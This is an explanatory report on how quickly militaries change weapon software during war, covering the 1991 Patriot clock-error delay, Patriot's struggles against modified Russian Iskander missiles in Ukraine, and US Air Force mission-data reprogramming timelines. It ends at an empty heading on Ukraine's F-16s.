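# How fast militaries have changed weapon software during wartime

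## What it means to change a weapon's software, and how speed is measured

Militaries change the software in their weapons while they fight. An air force adds a newly discovered radar to the list of threats its fighters carry, a drone maker alters a radio that the enemy has learned to jam, or engineers correct a fault that only showed up in combat. The speed of such changes now matters for arms control too, because many remotely piloted drones could pick their own targets if they had different software. If a weapon's autonomy depends on its software, that speed affects how soon a military that has promised not to use autonomy could switch it on.

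The speed of software changes worries people who design treaties, as the physicist Jürgen Altmann explained in *Verification Is Possible* (2024). The same aircraft can attack under a person's remote control or under its own computer's control, and only the software differs. Even if an army let inspectors read that software, it could upload another version soon after they left. Altmann counts around 40 countries with armed uncrewed aircraft. Any promise to keep these aircraft under human control would be voluntary for now. UN-backed talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with a plan to work on a possible accord by 2028 but no binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

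Opinions vary on how quickly a weapon's software can be changed. "You can update software instantly," one expert told the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) thought conversion to full autonomy could be as simple as "throwing a (software) switch" for a weapon that already finds, tracks and ranks targets and waits only for a person's "go". But they also expected that any fully autonomous weapon worth having would need extensive development and testing, with the machine actually in control. The switch is quick if somebody has already built and tested everything it depends on. The weapon then has a latent function, meaning the hardware and software are aboard but the owner has switched the function off or not yet authorised it. If nobody has done that work, it has to come first and makes up most of the job.

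### Six kinds of change

"Software update" covers jobs of very different sizes. They are listed here from usually quickest to usually slowest, though a trivial repair to a big program can easily take less time than a difficult change to a small file.

An operator can change a weapon's setting as quickly as turning a knob, without anyone writing code. The standard example is the Phalanx, a gun that defends warships. Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* describes how its crew can set it to scan for incoming missiles and fire on them by itself. This is also the clearest case of a latent function, and the reason the "switch" image is reasonable.

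A mission data file is a table of known radars, jammers and responses that an aircraft's electronic-warfare system consults. When the system picks up a signal, it measures properties such as frequency and pulse spacing, then looks for a match in the table. Engineers can change the table without rewriting the program that reads it, but the table can hold only the kinds of threat and response that the program's designers allowed for. Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Unit Prepares For Ukraine F-16 EW Support* reports that a small US Air Force unit updated the file for Ukraine's donated F-16s before delivery.

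Firmware is the software stored in a device's own chips that runs its basic functions, such as a drone's motors or radio. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign "Secret" describes using jamming, which drowns a signal in noise, and spoofing, which replaces it with a false one, against Russian drones. Some drones, when jammed, turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. The officer's unit jams one until it turns, stops jamming until it comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel. For a time, the unit also impersonated the operator and sent a command to reconnect, which made drones drop their real controller, find no new one and fall to the ground. To fix either weakness, the drone's maker has to change how the drone responds when its signal fails or looks wrong, and on a small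 drone those instructions are usually in firmware.

The operational flight program is the main software of an aircraft system. In electronic warfare, it contains the methods for receiving, identifying and jamming signals, but no data on particular threats. If an enemy radar generates new signal patterns as it operates, no table of known patterns can list them, so engineers need a new way of recognising radars. That requires new program code, which must go through safety and security certification again. A typical update of this sort takes nearly two years, according to *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a study for the US Air Force by the research organisation RAND. Programmers told the researchers that they sometimes hide a workaround in the mission data file rather than wait, and that the workaround can then clash with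 the proper fix when it arrives.

A trained image-recognition model is harder to place in this order. If a drone's model learned to recognise tanks from pictures of bare ones, and the enemy then welds metal cages over the turrets, engineers have to retrain the model rather than fix a faulty line of code. This means collecting and labelling pictures of caged tanks, then checking that the retrained model has not also begun to mistake farm machinery for tanks. The retraining might take days, but the checking has no clear end because nobody can list in advance everything the camera will see.

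Hardware is the slowest to change because someone has to open up every weapon. The World Economic Forum (2022) published a proposal to use this slowness as a safeguard. Remotely piloted weapons would have no connection between their onboard processors and their firing circuits, so new software alone couldn't make them shoot. The idea suits a drone that launches missiles better than one that is itself the bomb, since steering into the target is most of the second drone's attack.

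### The steps of a change

For any kind of software change, someone has to notice a problem, diagnose it, write the change, test it, approve it, distribute it and install it. The fullest public description of these steps is the U.S. Department of the Air Force's manual for updating electronic-warfare equipment, *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021).

A pilot may report a new signal after a mission, or software may detect it by comparing intercepted signals against a database and flagging those outside the known limits. Engineers at a reprogramming centre then work out how the signal affects their own equipment. They may recommend changing the software, changing pilots' tactics, modifying or buying hardware, or doing nothing.

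If they write a change, they test it in the laboratory and, where necessary, in flight. They also check that it works with the equipment mechanics use to load and test it. In an emergency, the Air Force sends out new mission data before making that last check, but it does not allow this for an operational flight program.

New software needs approval at two levels. A major command issues a message permitting it, which the manual describes as "authorization, not direction", and commanders further down decide what their aircraft will load. The Air Force posts the file on a secure network, but units have to download it themselves, so somebody must first message or telephone them to say it is there.

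The next step is installation, which is done one aircraft at a time. Under the US Army's *Operational Flight Program/Mission Data File Uploading Procedures* for the Chinook transport helicopter, two avionics mechanics check that they have the right software version, then install it with a special loading device. An over-the-air update, which reaches a device by radio or network without a cable or a visit to a workshop, removes most of this step but leaves the other six unchanged.

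Vedula and colleagues asked people who do this work to estimate how long the stages take, but did not time them. Testing new software for an F-16 took nine months at best and two years at worst. Loading it usually took two or three days, but in the worst case it took 18 months or the unit never made the update.

### Response time and coverage time

Two measurements describe how fast a military changes a weapon's software. Response time runs from when someone first notices a problem to when the first unit uses the changed software. Coverage time runs from then until nearly all units of that type have the change.

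Official targets often measure a different period. For emergency changes, the Department of the Air Force wants the reprogramming centre to release new software within 24 hours. For urgent changes, it wants the software to reach flying units within 72 hours. Both periods begin only once a command has validated the need for a change, so they exclude the hours or months before validation. They also exclude the time spent loading the software. A 24-hour goal is therefore compatible with the view of experts interviewed by Vedula and colleagues that even a priority change to the data on one known threat can take weeks or months.

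An invented example shows how much the measured speed of a software change depends on where measurement starts and stops. An army has 900 armoured vehicles, each with an anti-drone jammer. The enemy changes its drones' radios, and the jammers stop working.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A crew notices that its jammer no longer stops the drones |
| 4 | Engineers receive the report and a recording of the new signal |
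| 7 | They find the cause |
| 8 | They finish writing the fix, after one day's work |
| 13 | They finish testing it |
| 15 | Headquarters approves it |
| 17 | Mechanics load the first vehicles |
| 88 | 95 per cent of the vehicles have the fix |

The response time is 17 days and the coverage time is 71 days. Six teams, each loading two vehicles a day, update 12 vehicles a day. They therefore reach 855 vehicles, or 95 per cent of the 900, on their 72nd day of work, 71 days after they began. Writing the fix in an hour would save less than a day, while doubling the number of loading teams would save 36 days. An over-the-air update could eliminate nearly all of the 71 days if the vehicles were switched on and in contact, but it would shorten the response time by at most two days.

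By day 60, the teams will have reached 528 vehicles. If the enemy changes its radios again that day, the other 372 will never have had a jammer that worked against the old radio before the new one appeared.

An army doesn't have to recall single-use weapons, such as cheap attack drones, to update them if the factory can put new software in the next batch and troops use up the old one. The coverage time is then roughly the time it takes to use up the stock, which may be weeks at a busy front and years in a peacetime depot. Any estimate for a whole force has to first establish which of these situations applies.

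### Terminal guidance and autonomous target selection

Much public reporting on "AI drones" conflates two software functions that differ considerably in how hard they are to add. Terminal guidance steers a weapon over the last stretch to a target a person has chosen. With autonomous target selection, the software chooses what to strike without a person picking the individual target.

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small drone that its pilot flies through its onboard camera, and in this war it usually carries explosives. A pilot might mark a truck on the screen, then lose the control link, the connection used to steer the drone, to jamming a few hundred metres from the target. With terminal guidance, an onboard computer keeps the marked shape in the middle of the picture and flies the drone into it. With autonomous target selection, the operator could instead send the same drone to a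 stretch of road, where the software would identify the trucks and select which one to hit.

The second drone fits the definition of an autonomous weapon in a 2012 Pentagon directive, quoted in Altmann and Sauer's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017): once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". It is unclear what counts as selecting. Gubrud and Altmann asked whether an operator has to place a cursor on the target, or whether it is enough to say "Go" when only one group of possible targets is in view. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still found no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. Under the definitions used here, a drone that outlines three vehicles and strikes whichever one its pilot taps is using terminal guidance, even though the software does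 much of the choosing.

An army with terminal guidance already has the camera, the guidance computer and the connection from that computer to the drone's controls, all of which autonomous target selection also needs. It may still lack a model that can distinguish a target from everything else on the road, evidence that the model works in bad light and against camouflage, and an order to use it. Terminal guidance therefore considerably shortens the time needed to add autonomous selection, but the army can't simply turn it on.

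### Which fixes become public

Officials and companies like to announce fast fixes, but their announcements don't always say how long a fix took to reach every aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35* cites an official release that credits one squadron with helping to halve a production timeline. That is an improvement in the centre's work, but it doesn't show when the last aircraft received the result. In another official release, on the US military's media service DVIDS, General Mark Kelly of Air Combat Command calls for airmen who can "reprogram at the speed of relevance", an aim he states without giving a duration.

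Slow and failed fixes mostly stay secret, because an army that admits its jammers have been useless for three months shows the enemy which methods are working, and a manufacturer that makes the same admission may lose its next contract. American units must report the start and stop times of each reprogramming job, but the reports go to their commands and the reprogramming centres rather than to the public. A disaster occasionally exposes a slow case, as the deaths of 28 American soldiers did with the Patriot delay of 1991. The public record is therefore skewed towards quick successes, with a few notorious failures and very few ordinary cases, so a published time is better read as what a military achieved when things went well than as its average.

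Enemy reports are useful for measuring how quickly a military changes its software, because the enemy has no reason to flatter the other side's engineers. When a spoofing technique stops bringing down drones, the people who relied on it know roughly how long the fix took. However, they see only the drones that come their way, and they have an interest in promoting their own successes.

A company that promises "a new version every two weeks" is giving the interval between releases, not a response time or a coverage time. Each version may fix a fault that soldiers reported last week or one they reported last winter. The interval also doesn't show who has the new version. In the invented army above, the six teams can update 168 vehicles every two weeks. If the engineers released a new version every two weeks, and the teams always updated the vehicles that had waited longest, fewer than a fifth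 of the 900 vehicles would have the latest version at any time, and each vehicle would be updated about once every 75 days.

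## The Patriot air defence system in 1991 and in Ukraine

The delay in fixing Patriot's software in 1991 is unusually well documented because the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, investigated it. A congressional subcommittee had asked GAO why 28 American soldiers died in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The auditors interviewed the people who maintained the software, examined the relevant parts of the program and checked the correction themselves. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) gives dates for most of the steps between the first report of the fault and the arrival of the fix.

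Patriot is a mobile American system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Each battery has a radar, a control station and eight launchers. The first battalion dates from 1982, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026). Patriot's designers expected it to face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe that flew at up to about twice the speed of sound. They also expected each battery to run for only a few hours in one place before moving to avoid detection. In the Gulf War, batteries stayed in place for long periods and faced Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. The fault at Dhahran grew worse the longer a battery ran and the faster its target flew.

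### How the clock error grew

When Patriot's radar detects something that could be a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be when the radar next looks for it. The system then examines only a small area around the predicted position, called the range gate. Finding the object there confirms that it is a Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the system loses the missile and doesn't fire.

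The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on time. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second since the computer was last switched on, and the computer multiplied this count by 0.1 to get seconds. But 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as a third has no exact form in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 binary digits. The computer dropped the remaining digits and so used a value about one part in a million too small. The error in the calculated time grew steadily for as long as the system stayed on.

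| Hours of continuous running | Error in calculated time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After eight hours the gate had shifted by 20 per cent. Patriot could no longer track a Scud once the shift reached 50 per cent, after about 20 hours. At that rate, the shift was about 250 per cent after 100 hours. The distances in the table imply a missile flying at about 2,000 metres per second. At GAO's approximate speed for a Scud, 3,750 miles per hour, the 100-hour shift would be nearer 575 metres, still far too much for Patriot to track the missile.

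This can't be the whole explanation, as the computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992). To follow a missile, the computer needs the time between two radar pulses, not the time since it was switched on. Suppose that after 100 hours of running, the radar sends two pulses one second apart. The faulty conversion puts the first at 359,999.6567 seconds and the second at 360,000.6567 seconds. Both times are about a third of a second slow, but the gap between them is correct to within a millionth of a second, in which time a Scud travels less than two millimetres.

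Skeel found that an earlier wartime update had stopped the errors from cancelling. Engineers had modified the program several times to cope with fast ballistic missiles, and at least one change added a more accurate way of converting the time. The program needed the new conversion in about half a dozen places, but the engineers did not insert it in all of them. The computer therefore subtracted an old, slightly slow time from a new, accurate one. In the example above, it would subtract 359,999.6567 from 360,001 and get 1.3433 seconds instead of one. It would then look for the Scud too far ahead, by the distance the missile travels in about a third of a second.

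By Skeel's account, a small inaccuracy in 20-year-old code was harmless until a hurried improvement made it dangerous. A short test would probably have missed the problem, because the gate moves only seven metres in the first hour. By September 1991, after the war, the Army had run an endurance test to check that long running times caused no other problems.

### Five days to write, ten to deliver

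American crews had little chance of discovering the drift themselves. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders chose not to attach portable ones because they feared these might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use portable recorders, and on 11 February 1991 the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing the 20 per cent shift after eight hours of operation.

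Army officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual because they assumed other crews didn't run their systems for eight hours at a time. They still confirmed the loss of accuracy and wrote a correction, which went into a new software version released on 16 February. They did not use the Israeli data to calculate when the system would stop working, although simple proportion gives 20 hours. On 21 February the project office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and told them a software change was on its way, but it didn't specify how many hours counted as very long.

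Alpha Battery, which protected Dhahran's air base, had been running for more than 100 hours when a Scud arrived on 25 February, so it must have been on by 21 February, the day of the warning. The battery did not engage the Scud, which hit the barracks. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

Engineers took five days to analyse the data, write the change and release it, and delivery took another ten. Officials attributed the delivery time to the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport during a war. An over-the-air update could have avoided most of those ten days. Faster programming would also have helped, but with the same ten-day delivery, even a correction released within an hour of receiving the data would not have reached Dhahran until 21 February.

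The 15 days are how long a fix took to reach one site, and the response time for the whole force may differ. Israeli crews may have noticed the drift before 11 February, and another battery may have received the new software before Dhahran did. GAO does not say when the last battery received it, so the time taken to update every battery is unknown.

The project office changed Patriot's software between August 1990 and February 1991 to suit conditions in the Gulf, with six modifications during the conflict. A crew also had to shut its battery down for at least one to two hours to install each one. A battery that received all six would have spent at least six to 12 hours out of action, so a commander expecting Scuds had a reason to postpone an update that had already arrived.

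Crews could have cleared the error without new software by switching the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Three restarts a day would have taken less than five minutes in total and kept the shift to about 20 per cent. The crews at Dhahran needed only an instruction to restart every eight hours. The project office had the data to write one on 11 February and could have sent it as a message, as it did with the vague warning ten days later.

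A restart might not have saved the 28 soldiers. It would have let the battery track the Scud and fire, but Skeel noted serious doubts about whether Patriot missiles could hit Scuds at all.

### Russian missiles that turn late

Ukraine uses Patriot mainly against much better missiles than the Scud. The Iskander-M is a Russian ballistic missile that flies up to 500 km from a mobile launcher, and the Kinzhal is a similar weapon launched from aircraft. Patriot is the only system in Ukrainian service that can stop the Iskander-M, according to the Associated Press's *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026). It worked very well at first. In the summer of 2023, Patriot batteries shot down all of the more than 30 ballistic missiles Russia fired at Kyiv, Defense One (2024) reported.

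In May 2025 the Ukrainian air force's spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said that Russia had improved the Iskander-M's flight path and that the missile released radar decoys as it approached its target (Interfax-Ukraine, *Russia modernizes Iskander-M missiles making them harder to shoot down*). Patriot's software calculates in advance where its interceptor will meet the incoming missile, and Ihnat explained that swerving makes that point harder to predict (The War Zone, *Ukraine’s Patriots Now Struggling To Intercept Enhanced Russian Ballistic Missiles*). The computer may therefore mispredict the missile's position, as it did at Dhahran, but in Ukraine the cause is the missile's change of course.

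Ihnat also said interception was still possible, and on 27 May he cited a recent attack in which Ukraine had shot down six of nine missiles, according to NV's *Patriot remains effective against upgraded Russian missiles* (2025). However, the Special Inspector General for Operation Atlantic Resolve (2025), who reports to Congress on US support for Ukraine, wrote that Ukrainian forces had struggled to use Patriot consistently because Russian missiles could now change trajectory and manoeuvre. On 28 June they shot down one of seven ballistic missiles. On 9 July they shot down seven of 13 missiles, though the inspector general doesn't say how many of the 13 were ballistic.

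The Financial Times reported on 2 October 2025 that Ukraine had intercepted 37 per cent of ballistic missiles in August and 6 per cent in September, according to the summary in *Russia modified its missiles to evade Ukrainian air defence* (Balachuk, 2025). Officials told the newspaper that missiles now followed a normal path before diving steeply or swerving.

RUSI's *Iskander* gives a different count, which covers the Iskander-M and, for most periods, the similar North Korean KN-23. The Royal United Services Institute, a defence research institute in London, published the analysis in November 2025.

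| Period | Missiles fired | Intercepted | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023, Kyiv only | More than 30 | All | 100% | Defense One |
| Start of 2025 to the summer | 128 | 20 | 16% | RUSI |
| June to September 2025 | 179 | 67 | 37% | RUSI |
| August 2025 | Not given | Not given | 37% | Balachuk |
| September 2025 | Not given | Not given | 6% | Balachuk |
| 1 to 24 October 2025 | 78 | 14 | 18% | RUSI |

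The two counts for 2025 are hard to reconcile, because a rate that peaked at 37 per cent in August and then collapsed could hardly have averaged 37 per cent over four months including September. The first row also isn't comparable with the others, because it covers a city with Patriot batteries while the later figures cover the whole country. Ukraine had only six batteries, so many of the missiles that got through were probably never within Patriot's range.

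A single good or bad night can also change the monthly interception rate considerably, because Ukraine tended to stop either most of the missiles in an attack or none of them. Ukraine shot down 67 missiles between June and September 2025, 52 of them in six attacks and only 15 in the other 44.

RUSI found a real decline in areas that had Patriot, but it began too early for the changes reported in 2025 to be the only cause. The interception rate there had already fallen to 15 per cent in 2024. The Russian changes may not have a single start date. In October 2025 Ihnat said Russia was gradually trying out modernised missiles and that the process was not new, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia's upgraded missiles challenge Ukraine's Patriot defense systems* (2025).

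Without a start date, nobody outside Russia can say how long its engineers took. The uneven results also make defenders slower to notice the problem. A Western official told the Financial Times that the first sign of a change was a marked drop in interceptions. Even a successful defence has many nights without a single interception, so defenders need to see several attacks before they can tell a modified missile from bad luck.

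### How much of the Russian change is software

Ukrainian and American officials agree that the missiles behave differently near the end of their flight. The idea that Russia achieved this by changing software is a reasonable inference. The missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann told the Financial Times, in remarks republished by Firstpost, that a steeper final dive is "something you can programme in the missile".

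One of the three explanations RUSI considered is that Russia might be sending the missiles higher so that they come down faster and more steeply. The sideways force a missile can use to turn grows with the square of its speed, so a missile moving twice as fast can turn with four times the force. The higher path would reduce the missiles' range, but many recent targets were within 200 km of Russian-controlled territory. The change would require only minor software changes, if any, because most missiles of this type can already fly several paths. However, PAC-3, Patriot's most capable interceptor, was designed to hit targets faster than the Iskander-M, which counts against this explanation.

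Better decoys would fit the reports of a software upgrade more closely. The Iskander-M can carry six decoys in its base. A PAC-3 has its own radar and is good at telling decoys from warheads, so a decoy has to send that radar convincing false signals. How well it does this depends largely on its software. RUSI found this explanation plausible but had no direct evidence for it. It doubted the remaining explanation, that Russia was overwhelming the defences with larger salvos, because Ukraine seemed to do better when more of the missiles arrived at once.

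The Iskander-M's ability to turn late in its flight may not be new. A Russian engineering association wrote in 2019 that the missile changes course constantly, especially as it nears its target. If that was accurate, Russia may have made fuller use of an existing capability, which would be close to switching on a latent function. The public evidence isn't enough to distinguish this from a new guidance program or a change in how crews plan their launches.

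### Patriot's updates in reply

The public record of Patriot's response includes several statements that work was under way, but no date on which Ukrainian batteries received new software to counter the modified missiles.

In May 2025 Ihnat said he thought Ukraine's partners were already working on the problem. By October officials had told the Financial Times that Ukraine shared data from Patriot engagements with the Pentagon and American manufacturers, who used it for updates that often lagged behind Russia's changes. On 7 November the Ukrainian defence attaché, Major General Borys Kremenetskyi, said that Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, which make the system and its interceptors, were working with Ukraine on intercepting the upgraded missiles (Roaten, *Ukraine works with RTX, Lockheed to update Patriot air defences*). In February 2026 the Ukrainian MP Yehor Chernev said that Ukraine was still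 sending strike data to the manufacturers to help improve the PAC-3 (RBC-Ukraine, *Ukraine shares Russian strike data to help upgrade Patriot PAC-3 missiles*, 2026).

The work was therefore still going on about nine months after Ihnat's first remarks, though Ukraine did not necessarily wait that long for an update. The officials' complaint about lagging updates suggests that some had arrived, and engineers could have released several while working on the next. Manoeuvring missiles are also a harder problem than the 1991 clock error, which followed a simple rule and could be removed for good with one correction. Engineers need data from many engagements to learn how a missile manoeuvres, and Russia can then change the manoeuvre.

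Lockheed Martin has described improving the newest PAC-3 interceptor through new guidance algorithms without altering its hardware, UNITED24 Media reported, but that work was aimed at drones and cruise missiles. Most of the public dates for Patriot improvements concern equipment. On 18 November 2025 the Pentagon's arms-sales agency, DSCA, announced in *Ukraine* (2025) that the US government had approved a possible $105 million sale that included upgraded launchers. Lockheed Martin's next interceptor, the PAC-3 Edge, is due to begin tests in 2027 and enter service in 2031, according to ipress.ua's *Patriot готують до нових ракетних загроз*.

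The interception rate rose in mid-2025 and then fell again. A Patriot update that worked until Russia changed its missiles again could explain this pattern, but no official has said that this happened, and a few nights of unusually successful interceptions could also produce it.

Shortages made the figures even harder to interpret in 2026. The war with Iran used up many Patriot interceptors, and the Associated Press estimated in August that the American stock had fallen by at least 65 per cent. Ukraine shot down seven ballistic missiles on the night before 27 August, after a new delivery, according to 24 Канал's *Украинская ПВО вновь начала сбивать российские баллистические ракеты* (2026). By late October the United States was delaying PAC-3 deliveries but still sending older PAC-2s, as Vivdych reported in *US delays the Patriot missiles Ukraine needs against ballistic strikes* (2026). RUSI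 thinks the PAC-2 may cope less well with missiles that turn late in flight, so the interception rate could fall without any new change to Russian missiles.

Warnings and tactics also affect the results. Late American launch alerts force crews to use more interceptors per missile, the aviation expert Valerii Romanenko said in NV's *Patriot batteries struggle to down Russian ballistic missiles without U.S. alerts* (2026). Crews used to launch two to four interceptors at each ballistic missile, but by spring 2026 some were managing with one, a unit commander said in Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Air Force*. The commander said they were trying to use as few interceptors as possible.

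## Updating the threat data of American combat aircraft

Patriot's engineers had to change the program that ran the system. American combat aircraft keep data about enemy radars in a separate mission data file, so the common task of updating that data doesn't require changing the program. The US Air Force has updated such files for decades, and the unit now responsible for most of them aims to finish an urgent update in three hours.

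### How an aircraft recognises a radar

A radar warning receiver picks up signals from radars that might be tracking the aircraft and looks up each one in the mission data file. Operators once searched through tables by hand. Vedula and colleagues describe the automated version as still "essentially a memory game".

Suppose the file lists a missile system's radar as sending 2,000 to 2,200 pulses a second. If the radar's crew switch to 3,100, the receiver still detects the signal but finds no matching entry. The pilot learns that something is transmitting, but not which missile it guides or how far away to stay.

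The aircraft's jammer needs the file too. *Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare in NATO* (Bronk, 2025) explains that a fighter's jammer is much weaker than a large ground radar, so it is unlikely to succeed by drowning the radar in noise. More sophisticated jammers record the radar's pulses and send back slightly altered copies, which make the radar miscalculate the aircraft's distance. The alterations have to suit how that particular radar transmits. If the file has no entry for a radar, the pilot can therefore lose both the warning and the defence against it.

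Mission data files were a useful shortcut in the mid-1960s, when changing a program meant physically burning it into memory chips. Enemy radars also changed slowly then, because their signals depended on their circuits. Bronk reports that Russian and Chinese forces now regularly change the signals of most of their notable ground and naval radars through a simple USB connection.

### Following one unknown signal

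Twelve American F-35 fighters arrived in Germany on 16 February 2022, eight days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They patrolled NATO's eastern border and recorded the signals of air defences. Their commander, Colonel Craig Andrle, said in Defense News' *The US Air Force sent F-35s to defend NATO* (2023) that intelligence staff knew where a Russian SA-20 air defence system stood, but the F-35's software did not recognise its radar. Andrle thought the SA-20's crew might be using a "war reserve mode", a way of transmitting that a military holds back in peacetime so that nobody can record it.

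Collection had succeeded because an aircraft with good sensors was in range when the radar came on, which nobody can schedule. Many other aircraft pick up enemy signals but have no equipment to record or store them, and some manufacturers' contracts restrict the Air Force's access to the data.

Software then sets aside the signals it can identify, and analysts study the rest. They have to decide whether an odd signal comes from a new radar, an old radar in a new mode, or a civilian transmitter that looks similar. Bronk points out that this was easy with the SA-20 because analysts could match the strange signal to a known site. In a direct war with Russia, many unfamiliar signals would come from systems that nobody had yet located.

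Once analysts are confident, they add the radar to a shared database. Specialists then build a computer model of it and write the new entry. They can't use the same entry on every aircraft, because different receivers take different measurements and need different file formats. A single change by a Russian crew can therefore create work for many American teams.

The teams test each new file against a simulation of the radar to catch errors. For example, an entry that covers too wide a range of signals could make the receiver label a friendly radar as a missile site. When the file passes, the reprogramming centre sends it to the air bases. Mechanics remove any equipment that could start a fire before loading the file and put it back afterwards, which takes a few hours.

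In the SA-20 case, troops updated the data and loaded it back into the jet. Defense News doesn't report how long this took. The F-35s went home in early May, so if the new data reached them during the deployment, as the account implies, the process took less than about 11 weeks.

### RAND's estimates

In 2020 and 2021, Vedula and colleagues gathered best-case, average and worst-case estimates for each step. The best case was an emergency change to the data on one enemy radar or jammer. The average case reflected ordinary working experience, and the worst was usually a low-priority job with several mishaps, such as a broken computer or an absent specialist.

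| Step | Best case | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Process it automatically | A few seconds | A few seconds | A few minutes |
| Analyse it | Immediately, or 1 hour | 1 to 4 days | 3 months |
| Share and store the result | Minutes | 4 hours | 3 days |
| Gather and study intelligence on the radar | Days | 1 month | 6 months, with new collection needed |
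| Write the new mission data file | Within 1 week | 6 months | Never, for lack of intelligence |
| Load it | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

This table omits testing because the study's testing figures evidently describe operational flight programs. Elsewhere, the researchers write that testing and certifying a mission data file takes hours, though there may first be a wait for a free computer.

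The best-case times for each step, from recording the signal to loading the file, add up to roughly two weeks. The average times add up to more than seven months. Most of the difference comes from writing the file, which takes six months on average. The researchers based their averages on routine updates, which aircraft receive at regular intervals, so much of the six months is probably spent waiting for the next scheduled release. In an emergency, the longest steps are gathering intelligence and writing the file.

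These estimates from memory are too old to describe how the process works now, but they are still the only public figures that cover it from start to finish.

The researchers found that the delays had several causes. The process has many small steps, most of them at least partly manual, so speeding up one mostly lengthens the queue at the next. There were too few specialists, and those the Air Force had trained often changed jobs or left. Some intelligence waited months for someone to enter it in the database. The person who first noticed a changed signal often had no authority to start work on it. Experts told the researchers that basic automation might at best make the process ten times faster, reducing one stage from months to days.

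Even that would fall far short of what the researchers thought the Air Force needed, which was reprogramming "on the order of seconds to minutes". They applied this standard only to the most adaptable radars, which can produce new signals as they operate. They considered a year or more acceptable for old radars that rarely change, and weeks to months for more important ones studied in peacetime. During fighting against a weaker enemy, hours or days would be enough. Crews can already work around an unidentified radar by sharing intelligence with each other, which may take a few dozen minutes, so a new file is useful only if it arrives sooner.

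The researchers based the standard on interviews, military doctrine and imagined missions near Kaliningrad and in the Arctic, not on cases where aircraft were lost because a file arrived late. It is a reasonable estimate of how quickly the newest radars could make updates necessary, but many radars in a real war will be old ones, so it doesn't show that a two-week update is useless.

### The three-hour goal

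The Air Force created the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing in 2021, partly to speed up this work. The wing, based at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, reprograms more than 70 systems. Colonel Joshua Koslov, then the wing's commander, said in Breaking Defense's *180 minutes to kill* (2023) that the Air Force had updated F-15s and B-52s every quarter. "Our goal, our moonshot, is three hours," he said. He added that the wing would reserve three-hour updates for the most dangerous threats.

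The steps included in the three hours have varied. In 2023, the three hours started when pilots detected a threat. The wing would then have to receive the data, analyse it, write files for different aircraft and send them out. Koslov admitted that there was no way yet to move terabytes of data from the front that fast. By mid-2024, in Breaking Defense's *Rapid Raven*, the three hours started when the wing received intelligence about the threat, which leaves out the data transfer he had said was not yet possible. Neither version clearly includes loading the file into aircraft.

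A delay in loading a new file can cancel the benefit of producing it quickly, as Koslov's story from a Red Flag air combat exercise shows. A unit of older fighters "lost" several aircraft to a simulated threat that was missing from their files. Experts at the Eglin reprogramming centre sent back a new file within a day or so, in time for the next mission, but the unit didn't know it had arrived, flew without it and lost again. The unit loaded the file before the following mission and survived. The missed file had added another day to the response time.

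Some of the speed comes from checking less. *Breathing AIR into MDF reprogramming*, by Aronson, a public affairs officer from the wing, describes a wartime process built around a "risk matrix". Engineers can leave the full technical review unfinished, tell commanders how much risk the file carries, and let them decide whether to use it. One of the wing's squadrons tried parts of this process at several exercises, up to Red Flag 23-1. The trade makes sense if pilots would otherwise face a radar that is missing from their file entirely. It also means that peacetime and wartime update times may be for files of different quality.

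The wing tested its speed in its own exercise, Rapid Raven 24-1. According to Aronson's *Rapid Raven 24-1*, the wing simulated round-the-clock operations, starting with an emergency request for new mission data on a complex new transmitter. The planners chose threats in several frequency bands so that most of the wing's systems would need changes. Staff recorded how long their work took, but the official account does not include the times.

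In mid-2024, Koslov said that more than half of the wing's systems had met the deadline, which Breaking Defense calculated to be at least 35 of about 70. Koslov didn't name them. The outlet guessed that they were mostly the newer ones, which is plausible because older electronics often need custom work. He also gave no times for the rest, so the figure doesn't distinguish a system that missed the deadline by ten minutes from one that took three weeks.

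After the exercise, the wing's chief engineer, Dylan Duplechain, said the process could go faster with modern, protected communication links and AI tools to help people make decisions. Koslov still thought sending data to Eglin, where most of the experts were, was the best near-term approach.

The Rapid Raven exercise is good evidence that the wing can write many files quickly once it knows what to write, but much weaker evidence of how soon a pilot would benefit in a war. The wing started with a request that somebody had already marked as an emergency, and Aronson mentions no aircraft that loaded the finished files. In a war, China would probably attack the links to Florida and could reveal several hidden radar modes on the first night.

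### Ukraine's F-16s

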